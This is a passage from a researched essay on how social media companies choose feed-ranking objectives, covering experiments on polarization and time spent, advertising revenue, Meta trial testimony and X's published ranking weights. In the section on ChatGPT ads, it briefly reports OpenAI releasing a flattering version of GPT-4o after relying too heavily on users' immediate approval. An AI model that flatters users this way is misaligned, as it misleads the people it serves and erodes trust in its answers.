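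The finding that ranking changes what people see is well supported. Researchers found this effect on Facebook, Instagram and X, with and without the platform's cooperation, and many of the differences were large.

### Time on the platform

There is also good evidence that removing personalized ranking reduces the time people spend on a platform. In the 2020 experiment, people with the normal feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American monthly user, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more, a fall of about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). Fortune (2023) reports that participants spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites instead. On X, 82% of the people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed said they used the app at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

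It is less clear what a company would lose by keeping personalized ranking but changing what it rewards. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested one such change in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity*. Their browser extension re-ordered the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the summer of 2024. The study lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. These made up about a tenth of the posts people saw.

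The extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some participants, cutting their exposure to these posts by 91%. For others it added extra ones, raising exposure by 23%. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect would be small.

Their experiment was too small to reassure companies much about engagement. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These differences could easily be due to chance. If they were real, the new ranking reduced likes by about a sixth and reposts by more than a third. Companies that test for changes of a few hundredths of a percent would probably reject a ranking with losses that large.

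### Feelings and opinions

The same experiment found small effects on people's feelings toward the other party, rated from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). After a week with fewer hostile posts, ratings were 2.1 points warmer than in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). After a week with more of them, ratings were 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-term growth in partisan dislike in the United States. The version published in *Science*, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), reports no detectable difference in the effects between the parties.

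In short surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts also reported feeling about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so these effects were probably brief.

The intervals for warmth come close to zero. Oddly, removing nearly all the hostile posts changed people about as much as adding a quarter more. The inserted posts, which came from other participants' feeds, may have been more striking than what people usually saw, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare.

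Experiments that replaced the whole ranking have had less consistent effects on attitudes. In the Twitter audit, tweets from the engagement feed made people feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents than tweets from the chronological feed did, but people reported these feelings just after reading each tweet. Guess and colleagues found that three months of a chronological feed had no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

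In two related experiments on Facebook, researchers changed what people saw but detected no change in their political attitudes. In the first, they removed reshared posts from some people's feeds, which cut political news by more than half, and those people knew less about the news afterwards. In the second, they showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources.

Meta's involvement is a reason for some caution about these findings. The lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over what they wrote, but the project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission", according to the University of Technology Sydney. Facebook's emergency changes are less likely to explain the lack of effect on attitudes. If those changes widened the gap in misinformation between the two feeds, they should have made any difference in attitudes easier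 to find.

The experiment on X suggests another explanation. About 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed. Those the researchers moved to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely than the rest to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. A combined index of their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Moving people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no such effect. Neither switch changed partisanship or hostility between the parties.

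Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed explain much of this asymmetry. Of the people who moved to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% ended up following conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Posts from those accounts also appear in a chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off doesn't undo its effect. Most people in the 2020 experiment had presumably used ranked feeds for years. If ranking had already shaped whom they followed and what they thought, switching it off for three months might well have changed nothing.

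The explanation is plausible but rests on one experiment on one platform. People who used the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default, and they may react to ranking differently from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Most of the change seems to have come from Republicans and independents. There is fairly good evidence that ranking can alter people's mood while they read, but much weaker evidence that it changes their political opinions. However, the failure to find effects on Facebook is weaker evidence against such changes than it first appeared.

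### When everyone's feed changes

An owner who changes the objective usually changes it for everyone, but these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people scattered among many millions. A simple model shows why the results can differ. Let x be 1 if a user has the new ranking and 0 if not, and let X be the share of other users who have it. Suppose the user's warmth toward political opponents is

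warmth = c + a × x + b × X.

X stays close to zero during an experiment, so comparing users with and without the new ranking gives a. When the company launches the ranking for everyone, x and X both go from 0 to 1, and warmth changes by a + b. Suppose an experiment finds that a is 2 points. If b is 3, the launch changes warmth by 5 points, two and a half times the measured effect. If b is −1.5, the launch changes it by only 0.5 points, a quarter of the measured effect. The experiment can't show which value of b is closer to the truth.

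Part of b depends on the people who write the posts. A few hundred people installing a browser extension won't lead a political party to change its tone. But if X pushed hostile posts down for everyone, a party that had learned to attack its rivals, as one in Poland said it had after Facebook's 2018 change, would have a reason to attack them less. If it did, the effect on users would be larger than in the experiment. The effect would be smaller if parties instead learned to phrase their attacks so that the language model missed them, which they might. Facebook's test on creators suggests that extra likes have little effect on how much people post, at least at first, but it doesn't show how attention affects what they write.

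The effects could also differ if everyone's feed changed. In the browser experiment, participants' friends still had the old feed and could pass on the hostile posts they found there. If they also had the new ranking, they would have fewer to pass on. A wider change could make the loss in time spent larger or smaller. When everyone on a platform visits less, there are fewer new posts and replies to come back for, so the loss could exceed a fifth. But in the Facebook experiment, some people who lost the ranked feed went to TikTok and YouTube. A law that imposed chronological order on every platform would remove much of the reason to switch, so Facebook might lose less time than the experiment suggests.

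The pool of posts also stays the same during an experiment. The chronological feeds contained posts by people who had spent years learning what an engagement-based ranking promotes, and users may have found those accounts through that ranking. If Twitter's algorithm had already led people to write angrier tweets, both feeds in the audit would have been angrier, and comparing them would miss that part of the effect.

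Longer experiments can detect slow effects, as Facebook's two-year test of its quality scores did. But if only scattered users had the new feed, politicians and publishers would still have no reason to change what they post.

Studies of real launches include these wider reactions, but make it harder to separate causes. Shaw's analysis of Facebook's 2018 update, for example, found a shift toward less reliable news outlets but couldn't determine which part of the update caused it. A company could learn more by changing the ranking for whole regions, or for groups of people who mostly follow one another, and comparing them with similar groups. Outside researchers can re-order one person's screen without the platform's permission, but they would need its help to run an experiment like that. Platforms rarely give such help, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025)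 from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

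## Does advertising revenue dictate the objective?

A platform's owner can change everyone's ranking at once but may not be able to afford the consequences. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports that advertising brings in over 97% of Meta's revenue. Many people argue that a company this dependent on advertising has to maximize the attention it sells, so its owner only appears to choose the objective. If that is right, many of the choices made at Facebook, YouTube and TikTok fail the freedom test.

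### From attention to revenue

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, made an early version of the argument as doctoral students at Stanford. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), which described their search engine, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their prototype's first result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they thought an engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a major search engine didn't return an airline's homepage when people searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search, and a better engine would have made the advertisement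 unnecessary.

Brin and Page were worried about whose interests the results served, not how long people stayed. The argument about attention fits feeds better, because advertisements appear between the posts and people who scroll for longer pass more of them. Roughly,

ad revenue = users × time per user × ads per minute × price per ad.

If someone spends 40 minutes a day in an app and sees one ad a minute, and each ad earns half a cent, the company makes 20 cents a day from that person. Ten percent more time would add 2 cents, or $20 million a day for an app with a billion users.

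Showing 10% more ads, or charging 10% more for each, would add just as much revenue. Companies have relied heavily on these other factors. According to Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, the company showed only 4% more ads in the last quarter of 2017 than a year earlier, but the average price rose by 43%. Together, these increases imply growth of about 49%, close to the reported 48% rise in advertising revenue, and almost all of it came from price.

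Facebook's users also seem to tolerate more advertising without leaving. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 1,810 American users to install a browser extension. About one item in eight in their main feeds was an ad. The extension hid 82% of the ads from some of these users for six weeks, and they spent only about 6% more time on Facebook. The paper cites a nine-year experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which Facebook removed ads for a random 0.5% of its users. That experiment's results imply that 10% more ads would reduce time on Facebook by a little under 1%. If ad prices stayed the same, Facebook would earn about 9% more by adding them.

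Meta can also earn more by targeting ads better. In the experiment's second part, the extension replaced people's ads with ones Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Clicks on ads fell, and over nineteen weeks these people spent 13% less time on Facebook than their control group. Attention is worth money to Meta, but Meta can also raise revenue in other ways, and these can conflict with holding people's attention. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, called engagement and revenue "two critical, yet often conflicting objectives".

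### The goals Zuckerberg set

Meta's internal goals are better evidence that the company pursued attention. In February 2026, Mark Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in a lawsuit by a young woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had harmed her as a child. The jury later found Meta and YouTube liable. During the trial, her lawyer showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to increase users' screen time by double-digit percentage points, according to Cyprus Mail's *Zuckerberg says Meta no longer designs apps to maximize screentime* (2026).

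Reporters disagree about one of the targets. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a 2015 email that set a goal of increasing time spent by 12% in 2016. *Mark Zuckerberg takes the stand in landmark trial* (Najib, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 email that aimed for 12% over three years, less than 4% a year. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* reports that in a separate trial in Oakland, lawyers for four states introduced a 2016 email that called "teen time spent" Instagram's overall company goal.

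Zuckerberg said in a deposition for a New Mexico case that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" until sometime in 2017, and that the company had mostly focused on other metrics since (Fortune (2026)). In Los Angeles, he said he had decided that he didn't want teams to have specific goals for time, and that they "focused on utility and value instead".

Lanier also showed jurors later "milestones" that projected average daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. According to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), Zuckerberg replied that time spent was a "proxy" for whether people found the app valuable. The projected rise is 15% in three years, more than the 12% target if that target also covered three years. The milestones could be only forecasts, which any company that sells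 advertising needs for its budget, but employees whose managers check such a number every year may well treat it as a goal.

Another document, by Instagram head Adam Mosseri, is harder to explain as a forecast. He wrote that Reels, Instagram's short videos, had "driven time to all-time highs". He added that he personally hoped to put Instagram on course to overtake TikTok in time spent, which he called a "stretch goal", according to the local news site KQ2. Zuckerberg may have stopped setting time goals for teams while Mosseri kept one for himself.

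Zuckerberg argued in his defence that people use a thing more if it is valuable to them. Lanier asked whether they might also use it more because they were addicted. Zuckerberg said this could be true but he didn't think it applied to Instagram. Time spent on the app can't settle that by itself, because a feed that people value and one they can't put down can produce sessions of the same length, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model showed.

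He also testified that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. That suggests Meta has little to gain this year from keeping a 14-year-old scrolling, but the company may value young users for their later use of its products. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* describes an internal document from 2020 in which staff found that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook.

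The emails show that Meta pursued users' time as a goal in itself until at least 2016, and that Zuckerberg set that goal. They don't show that advertisers left him no alternative. He says he ended the time goals in 2017, and Meta has continued to earn almost all its revenue from advertising.

### Fifty million hours a day

In January 2018, Facebook (2018) announced that changes it made in the previous quarter, such as showing fewer viral videos, had reduced the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day. Zuckerberg put the reduction at about 5%, which implies a total of around a billion hours a day before the changes. Facebook had 1.4 billion daily users, so the average user's time fell by about two minutes a day, from about 43.

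A company that had to maximize attention would not have done that. But Facebook may not have given up any revenue. Its finance chief, David Wehner, told analysts that the biggest effect would be on passive video, where Facebook earned less for each minute people spent. Scrolling through posts leaves more places for ads than watching video does. If an hour of passive video earned a third as much as an average hour, losing 5% of all hours, all of them passive video, would have cut revenue by less than 2%, and by even less if some people went back to scrolling. Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, said the effect on revenue was "certainly not clearly negative".

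Advertising revenue rose 48% that quarter, but it had already been growing fast, so the rise doesn't show that the changes cost Facebook nothing. Facebook's shares fell by almost 5% in after-hours trading, according to City A.M.'s *Facebook beats expectations but worries market with time well spent crusade*, so investors may have expected the changes to cost it money. Facebook also had 700,000 fewer daily users in the United States and Canada than in the previous quarter, which Wehner attributed partly to the changes. That could have been the more serious loss, since Facebook loses all of a user's time when they leave.

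Zuckerberg told investors that the business would be stronger in the long run. Facebook's staff feared at the time that people who had stopped posting and commenting would eventually leave, so he may have given up some low-value time on the site to keep valuable users. The episode is good evidence that a company can rely on advertising without maximizing the time people spend, but it doesn't show that such a company will accept lower revenue.

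### Why Google showed fewer ads

Google's research on ad blindness is clearer evidence about revenue. Ad blindness means that people become less willing to look at or click on ads, often after seeing too many poor ones. A short A/B test mostly misses it, because showing more ads earns money at once, while people take months to lose interest. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain how Google's search advertising group measured ad blindness.

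The researchers ran an A/B test of new ads against old ones for several months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had learned during the test. To track this learning during the test, the researchers also showed the new ads each day to a fresh random group of people who almost always saw the old ones, and compared them with people who had been seeing the new ads for weeks. In ten such tests, people's willingness to click gradually settled at a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had seen.

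The effect can reverse the result of a short test. Suppose a page of search results has four ads, which get 4, 2, 1 and 1 clicks per 100 searches. Removing the last two cuts the total from 8 clicks to 6, so keeping them would look better in a week-long test. But if people who see only the better two become a third more likely to click, the total returns to 8 with half as many ads.

Google reduced the number of ads in its mobile search results by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, but don't say by how much. They conclude that "more ads equals more money" may hold in short tests but is misguided in the long run. In experiments on Facebook, users hardly reacted to ads, but those experiments measured time in the feed, whereas Google measured clicks on the ads.

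So Google gave up revenue for a while and seems to have got it back. The case shows that the most profitable policy depends on how far ahead the owner looks, though it doesn't show an owner putting users ahead of money. In Facebook's test of its quality scores, removing them similarly raised activity for a month but lowered it after two years. An owner who judges by weekly revenue may feel forced to keep a metric that an owner with a longer view would drop for purely commercial reasons.

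### Would subscriptions free the owner?

In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' model, a platform with ads earns the price of an ad × the ad load × time per user × the number of users. A platform with subscriptions earns its fee × the number of users, a formula that doesn't include time.

But Netflix judged new rankings by viewing time before it carried any ads, so advertising can't be the only reason companies measure attention. Advertising does make the metric more expensive to change. If Netflix had found a better sign of satisfaction in 2015, it could have let viewing fall without losing income, as long as members kept paying. When people spend less time on Facebook, the company has less ad space to sell, even if its users are happier.

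Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also used their experiment to simulate a Facebook that charged a fee and had no ads. Its profits were about the same as with advertising. Users did better with ads, because a fee puts people off much more than ads do. When the simulated users could choose between ads and a fee, only about 17% paid, and Facebook's overall results hardly changed.

The simulation's finding of equal profits is too uncertain to establish that Meta depends on advertisers by choice. The researchers asked people how much they would want for giving up Facebook for four weeks. To estimate what the same people would pay to use it, they multiplied the answers by 0.05, so someone who wanted $100 to leave counts as willing to pay $5. A different multiplier could change the profits from subscriptions considerably. The paper also acknowledges earlier research on how advertising encourages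 harmful content, including work by Acemoglu and colleagues in 2024, but the simulation holds the quality of content fixed. It therefore doesn't show whether a Facebook without ads would rank posts differently.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

When OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT in January 2026, it wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and said that it put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. It also promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier said it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy.

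ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly, and by the end of August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads Worldwide As Advertising Revenue Hits $1 Billion*). By 21 October, ChatGPT carried ads in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had advertised on it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Only people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see the ads.

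OpenAI probably loses less money by giving up time spent as a goal than TikTok would. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that advertisers can pay for views or clicks, and that the system chooses ads partly by what the user seems to want from the conversation. One question about running shoes may therefore earn OpenAI more than an hour of chat about someone's day, which also costs more to compute.

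The greater risk may be that the answers come to favour whoever is paying, as Brin and Page described. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how people could trust the answers of a model trained to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI denies that ads affect the answers, but outsiders can't see what it rewards in training or which metric decides its launches. It would also face other temptations without ads. About nine months before it announced any advertising, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o after relying too much on users' immediate approval.

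### What revenue rules out

Advertising revenue could dictate a single metric, because the company can't survive on any other, or it could rule out some metrics and leave the owner to choose among the rest. Suppose the app for practical skills would earn $30 million a year if it ranked by viewing time, $29 million by return visits, $27 million by survey answers and $20 million by the quiz on what people remember. The app costs $22 million a year to run, so the owner can't use the quiz but can choose any of the other three. If shareholders insist on at least $28 million, survey answers are ruled out too. Revenue dictates viewing time only if shareholders insist on more than $29 million.

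An owner's freedom to choose the objective therefore depends on who can overrule them. Zuckerberg's special shares give him most of the votes at Meta, although he owns a much smaller part of the company, so other shareholders can't outvote him. He used some of that freedom in January 2018 by telling investors that spending on security and other projects would significantly reduce profits. He testified in 2026 that he didn't care what happened "in terms of the next quarter or so". A hired chief executive might have lost the job after saying such things. Shareholder pressure is a weak excuse when Zuckerberg keeps a metric that his own staff have criticized.

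Voting control doesn't protect him from rivals. If TikTok holds people's attention better, some Instagram users may leave. Mosseri's private goal was to catch TikTok. In the 2020 experiment, people who lost Facebook's ranked feed spent more time on other apps. Such competition would also push a subscription service towards whatever keeps people watching.

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, and took it private in October 2022. Many large advertisers cut their spending, and in July 2023 he said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Musk has said that he wants X to maximize the time users don't regret, but the code that X released in January 2026 still ranks posts by predicted engagement. Engagement ranking continued despite the loss of advertisers, which suggests that something besides their money supports it. This before-and-after comparison is rough, because X still sells ads and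 had large debts to service, so Musk may have needed the remaining advertisers more than before.

Advertisers can also make some attention unprofitable. Many of those who left Twitter were worried about what might appear next to their ads. If a feed held people longest by showing them abuse or gore, it could lose more revenue from departing advertisers than it gained from the extra viewing time. The pressures on the owner therefore don't all favor more attention.

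On the whole, the evidence suggests that advertising revenue rules out some metrics but leaves companies a real choice among the others. Companies that rely on advertising have ranked by views, watch time, comments and survey answers. YouTube gave up a fifth of its views in a day, and Facebook cut viewing by 5% and remained very profitable. Each of these companies still needed people to keep coming back.

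How far that choice extends is unknown, because none of these cases clearly shows a company permanently accepting lower revenue. Someone who believes that revenue decides everything can say that Facebook and Google were only maximizing it over a longer period. That claim is hard to disprove, since almost any sacrifice can later be described as an investment. The best evidence against it would be a company launching a new ranking after its own long-running experiments had predicted a permanent loss of revenue. At Facebook, Stepanov's team wouldn't launch its limits on reshares if they materially reduced MSI, let alone revenue.

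## Is the metric the only lever an owner has left?

An owner who wants one post to reach more people, or one subject to reach fewer, can have staff promote the post or demote the subject directly, without changing the objective. X offers the best evidence on whether machine learning has removed these options, because the company has published ranking code from before and after the switch it says it made from engineers' rules to a learned model.

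### From thousands of features to one model

Twitter released its code on 31 March 2023, five months after Musk bought the company. A blog post, tianpan.co's *Going Viral on Twitter by Reverse-Engineering The Algorithm*, says the system computed around 6,000 features for the posts it was considering. A feature is a piece of information a model receives about a post, its author or its reader. Engineers had defined many of the features by hand. Fortune (2023) reported that the code contained labels such as "author_is_republican". Reactions collected in *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* mention another, "author_is_elon". The code didn't show what Twitter did with these labels, so they are weak evidence that it ranked Republicans or Musk differently.

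Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, 12 for a click through to a profile, and −369 for a report. Twitter also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

In January 2026 X published a new system based on the design of Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. Musk said the feed had been "purely AI" since November, according to Social Media Today. X said in January that it had removed every hand-engineered feature, and repeated the claim in the documentation for its May update (X, 2026). If that is right, the model learns what matters to a user only from the posts they have liked, replied to or shared.

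This claim concerns the model's inputs. The software still combines the model's predictions in a weighted sum, as it did in 2023. The documentation lists 15 predicted actions. Eleven are mostly signs of interest, such as liking, replying, watching a video or lingering on a post. The other four are choosing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. dicemanorama (2026) counted 19 in the May code itself. helloai noticed that the code had separate weights for different ways of sharing and measured lingering twice, which may explain the difference. Neither the January nor the May release gave the values of the weights.

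Twelve filters also remain. Ten run before scoring and mostly do housekeeping or apply users' own choices, removing duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts containing muted words and posts from blocked accounts. Two run after scoring. One keeps a single branch of each conversation, and the other removes deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. This last filter gives the owner the most discretion, because somebody at X has to decide what counts as spam or as too violent. X also lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

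### The numbers X published in August

On 13 August 2026 X released much more code, this time including the weights. Antipov (2026) lists many of them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The 2023 figures for likes and plain replies come from an analysis hosted by CSMaP, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
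|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 27 | 5 |
| Sharing by copying the link | not listed | 20 |
| Negative feedback (2023) or "not interested" (2026) | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Some readers divided the weight on reports, 234, by the weight on likes, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a note the next day to correct them. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a given viewer will react that way, and the average chance of a report is more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like. Suppose a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it. The chance of a like adds 0.01 to the post's score, and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.005. A rare reaction therefore needs a large weight to have much influence on the score. Because the weights multiply predictions, the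 fall in the weight on replies from 27 to 5 doesn't prove that X cares less about replies. The new model may predict them differently.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of X's code, counts about sixty predictions that X adds up to score a post and five adjustments it then makes to the total. Its author used AI to read the code, so the details need some care, but several match Antipov's. A second post from the same account keeps 62.5% of its score, and a third keeps 43.75%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. The third post from an account the user doesn't follow therefore keeps about a third of its score (0.4375 × 0.75 = 0.33), however much the model predicts the user will enjoy it.

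To help new authors, another rule lets X lift a post to around 15th or 16th place in the feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 views. A person chose that position, and the software calculates a score to match.

The effect of some hand-set rules depends on the model's predictions. When two people follow each other, X adds 15 to the weight on replies to their original posts, which raises it from 5 to 20. A friend's post with a predicted 1% chance of a reply gains 0.15 points, while one with a 10% chance gains 1.5. The engineers chose to make conversation between friends count for more, but how much each post gains depends on the model's prediction.

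The August code also contains parts that look older. About 24% of it is in Scala, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*. Most of the 2023 code was in Scala, but the May repository contained only Rust and Python. X may therefore have kept some of its older systems running beside the new model and left them out of the earlier releases.

### What outsiders can check

The May release showed that X rewarded both likes and replies, but not how many likes a reply was worth. With the August release, anyone who has the model's predictions for two posts can work out which one scores higher, but outsiders don't have those predictions. Antipov reports that X published the code for training its model along with synthetic data and smaller configurations, and the May release included a miniature trained model with two layers. Neither can reproduce the predictions that the full model, trained on real users'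 behaviour, makes about what a particular person will do.

That gap matters because, as the Knight Institute's essay points out, two models trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than two models trained on different data with the same algorithm. Critics who suspect that X favours one party could search the code for a rule about parties and find none, even if the model was promoting that party's posts because its supporters reply more. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) quotes a similar argument from the German media research institute, that Musk doesn't need to have programmers write his views into the code if the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. Experiments on users can detect a tilt, as Gauthier and colleagues did, but they can't show whether it comes from the weights, the predictions or the filters.

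Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to invite third parties to compare the published code with the code X runs. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports X's claim that outside researchers trained and ran its scoring model before the August release. This shows that the code works, but not that it produces the feed people see. The published code can also go out of date. In January Musk promised a new version every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026), but the next big update took about sixteen weeks.

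Users can now check whether X has limited the reach of their posts. *X is testing a tool* (Bell, 2026) describes the feature, which gives them a monthly summary of the labels X has applied to their account and posts. Some labels limit a post's reach regardless of its predicted likes and replies. Antipov found one reserved for emergencies, which puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. Another, for breaches of the rules on civic integrity, can restrict a post to its author's own page.

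### Does X measure "unregretted user-seconds"?

Musk has often said that X's goal is to maximize "unregretted user-seconds". In a January 2025 post, he complained that X was promoting too much negativity, which increased the total time people spent there but not the unregretted time. YouTube made the same distinction when it chose to count only watch time that viewers rated highly.

None of the 15 actions in the May documentation measures regret. The four negative actions come closest, but they record annoyance with a post or its author at the moment of reading. A person can spend an hour on an argument without taking any of those actions, then regret it the next morning.

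The August weights reward time spent on a post whether or not the user later regrets it. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 0.004 points for each second a user is predicted to spend on a post. A prediction of five minutes on an angry thread therefore adds 1.2 points, more than twice what a like predicted with certainty would add. X could multiply the seconds by the predicted chance that the user will later call them well spent, but neither that walk-through nor Antipov's list includes such a term. X sometimes places a survey 12th in the feed, but the published accounts don't cover its questions or whether the answers affect ranking.

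X might still use a survey on regret to decide which changes to launch, since ranking code doesn't show how a company judges its experiments. But 404 Media (2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that X's feed puts engagement above everything else. As far as outsiders can tell, X intends users to have unregretted time but has no working measure of it. Nineteen months after Musk said he disliked a result of the ranking, the published formula still rewarded the behaviour behind it.

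### Going around the score

Musk got faster results when he wanted more people to see his own posts. Platformer reported in February 2023 that he was angry because his tweet about the Super Bowl had received about 9 million views, while President Biden's had received about 29 million. Engineers worked through the night, and by the following afternoon they had exempted Musk's tweets from the usual filters and multiplied the tweets' scores by 1,000.

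An analysis by a researcher at ADM+S, an Australian research centre, found that views of Musk's tweets rose by 737% after the change, to about 8.4 times their previous level (*Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*). The rise is far smaller than the multiplier because a score only determines a post's place in the feed, and a tweet already at the top can't move any higher. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that people were more interested in Musk that week, but the timing fits Platformer's account. The multiplier applied whether or not anyone was likely to enjoy the tweets, so it overrode the metric completely.

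TikTok's "heating" bypassed the metric more fully, because staff set the number of views themselves. They didn't have to retrain a model or wait for an experiment, so the effect presumably began as soon as they selected a video. But staff had to pick each video individually, which may be why heating accounted for only a small share of the app's views.

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures. It wanted to affect far more videos than its staff could pick by hand, so it had human evaluators judge a sample and trained a model on their judgements to find similar videos. The change began with a small set of videos in the United States. YouTube reported that by December, Americans were spending 70% less time watching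 such videos when they were recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

This intervention took months, partly because YouTube had to collect the judgements and train the model first. The ordinary score still counted, but the intervention could push a video down no matter how long people were likely to watch or how satisfied they said they were. The 70% is YouTube's own figure and covers only videos its model classified as borderline, so it leaves out viewing time for any borderline videos the model missed.

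Meta has both reduced and increased the reach of political content at different times. In February 2021 it began testing a reduction on Facebook, first with a small share of users in a few countries. Some later changes adjusted the objective, for example by giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. In February 2024 Instagram and its sister app Threads used a rule outside the objective. They stopped recommending political posts from accounts a user didn't follow, however high the posts' predicted scores, unless the user changed a setting.

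On 7 January 2025 Meta reversed this policy. It said it would again recommend political content, based on what each person liked and viewed, and give people more control over how much they saw. Mosseri said the change would begin reaching American users of Instagram and Threads that week. Meta's decision restored the metric's influence over political posts. The company could move this quickly because it already had software to identify those posts and only needed to change how the feed treated them.

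### Which levers learning makes harder to use

Like the system that replaced Facebook's EdgeRank, X's new model has no manual setting for photos. For example, an owner who wants the model to treat photos differently for people who are grieving can't write that rule into it.

The owner can still multiply the score of every post with a photo by 1.2 after the model has finished. X already makes similar adjustments for strangers' posts, repeated authors and newcomers. Such a rule is crude because it ignores what the photo shows, but it takes effect the next time the software computes a feed. Learned ranking therefore prevents the owner from making some fine adjustments within the predictions, but the owner can still override the result.

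Machine learning has even made some of these blunt controls more useful. A rule about "political posts" or "hostile posts" once required a long list of keywords or a large staff of reviewers. X's May release includes a service that sorts new posts by category and checks them for spam and rule violations. With labels like these, X could demote hostile posts for every user, as Piccardi and colleagues, working outside the company, did for the participants in their study.

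All these controls work only on content that someone can identify. Engineers could boost Musk's account because they knew which posts were his, and YouTube could demote miracle cures because evaluators could recognize them. Nobody can write a rule for "posts this person will be glad to have read" without some way to tell which posts those are. An owner who wants to promote such posts therefore depends on the metric, and can't use a filter to make up for not measuring regret.

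Direct control can also go wrong when the target is easy to name. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that when Meta tried to cut political content more sharply, views of news from publishers it considered high-quality fell more than views of less trusted outlets, and complaints about misinformation rose. Meta dropped the plan. The change had worked immediately, but staff had misjudged what would replace the posts they removed.

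## Can courts, regulators or users take the choice from the owner?

The companies made almost all the decisions described so far, but in 2026 courts and regulators began to make some of them. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for how they had built their apps, Meta accepted court-enforced limits on teenagers' use, and the European Commission told TikTok that it might have to redesign its service.

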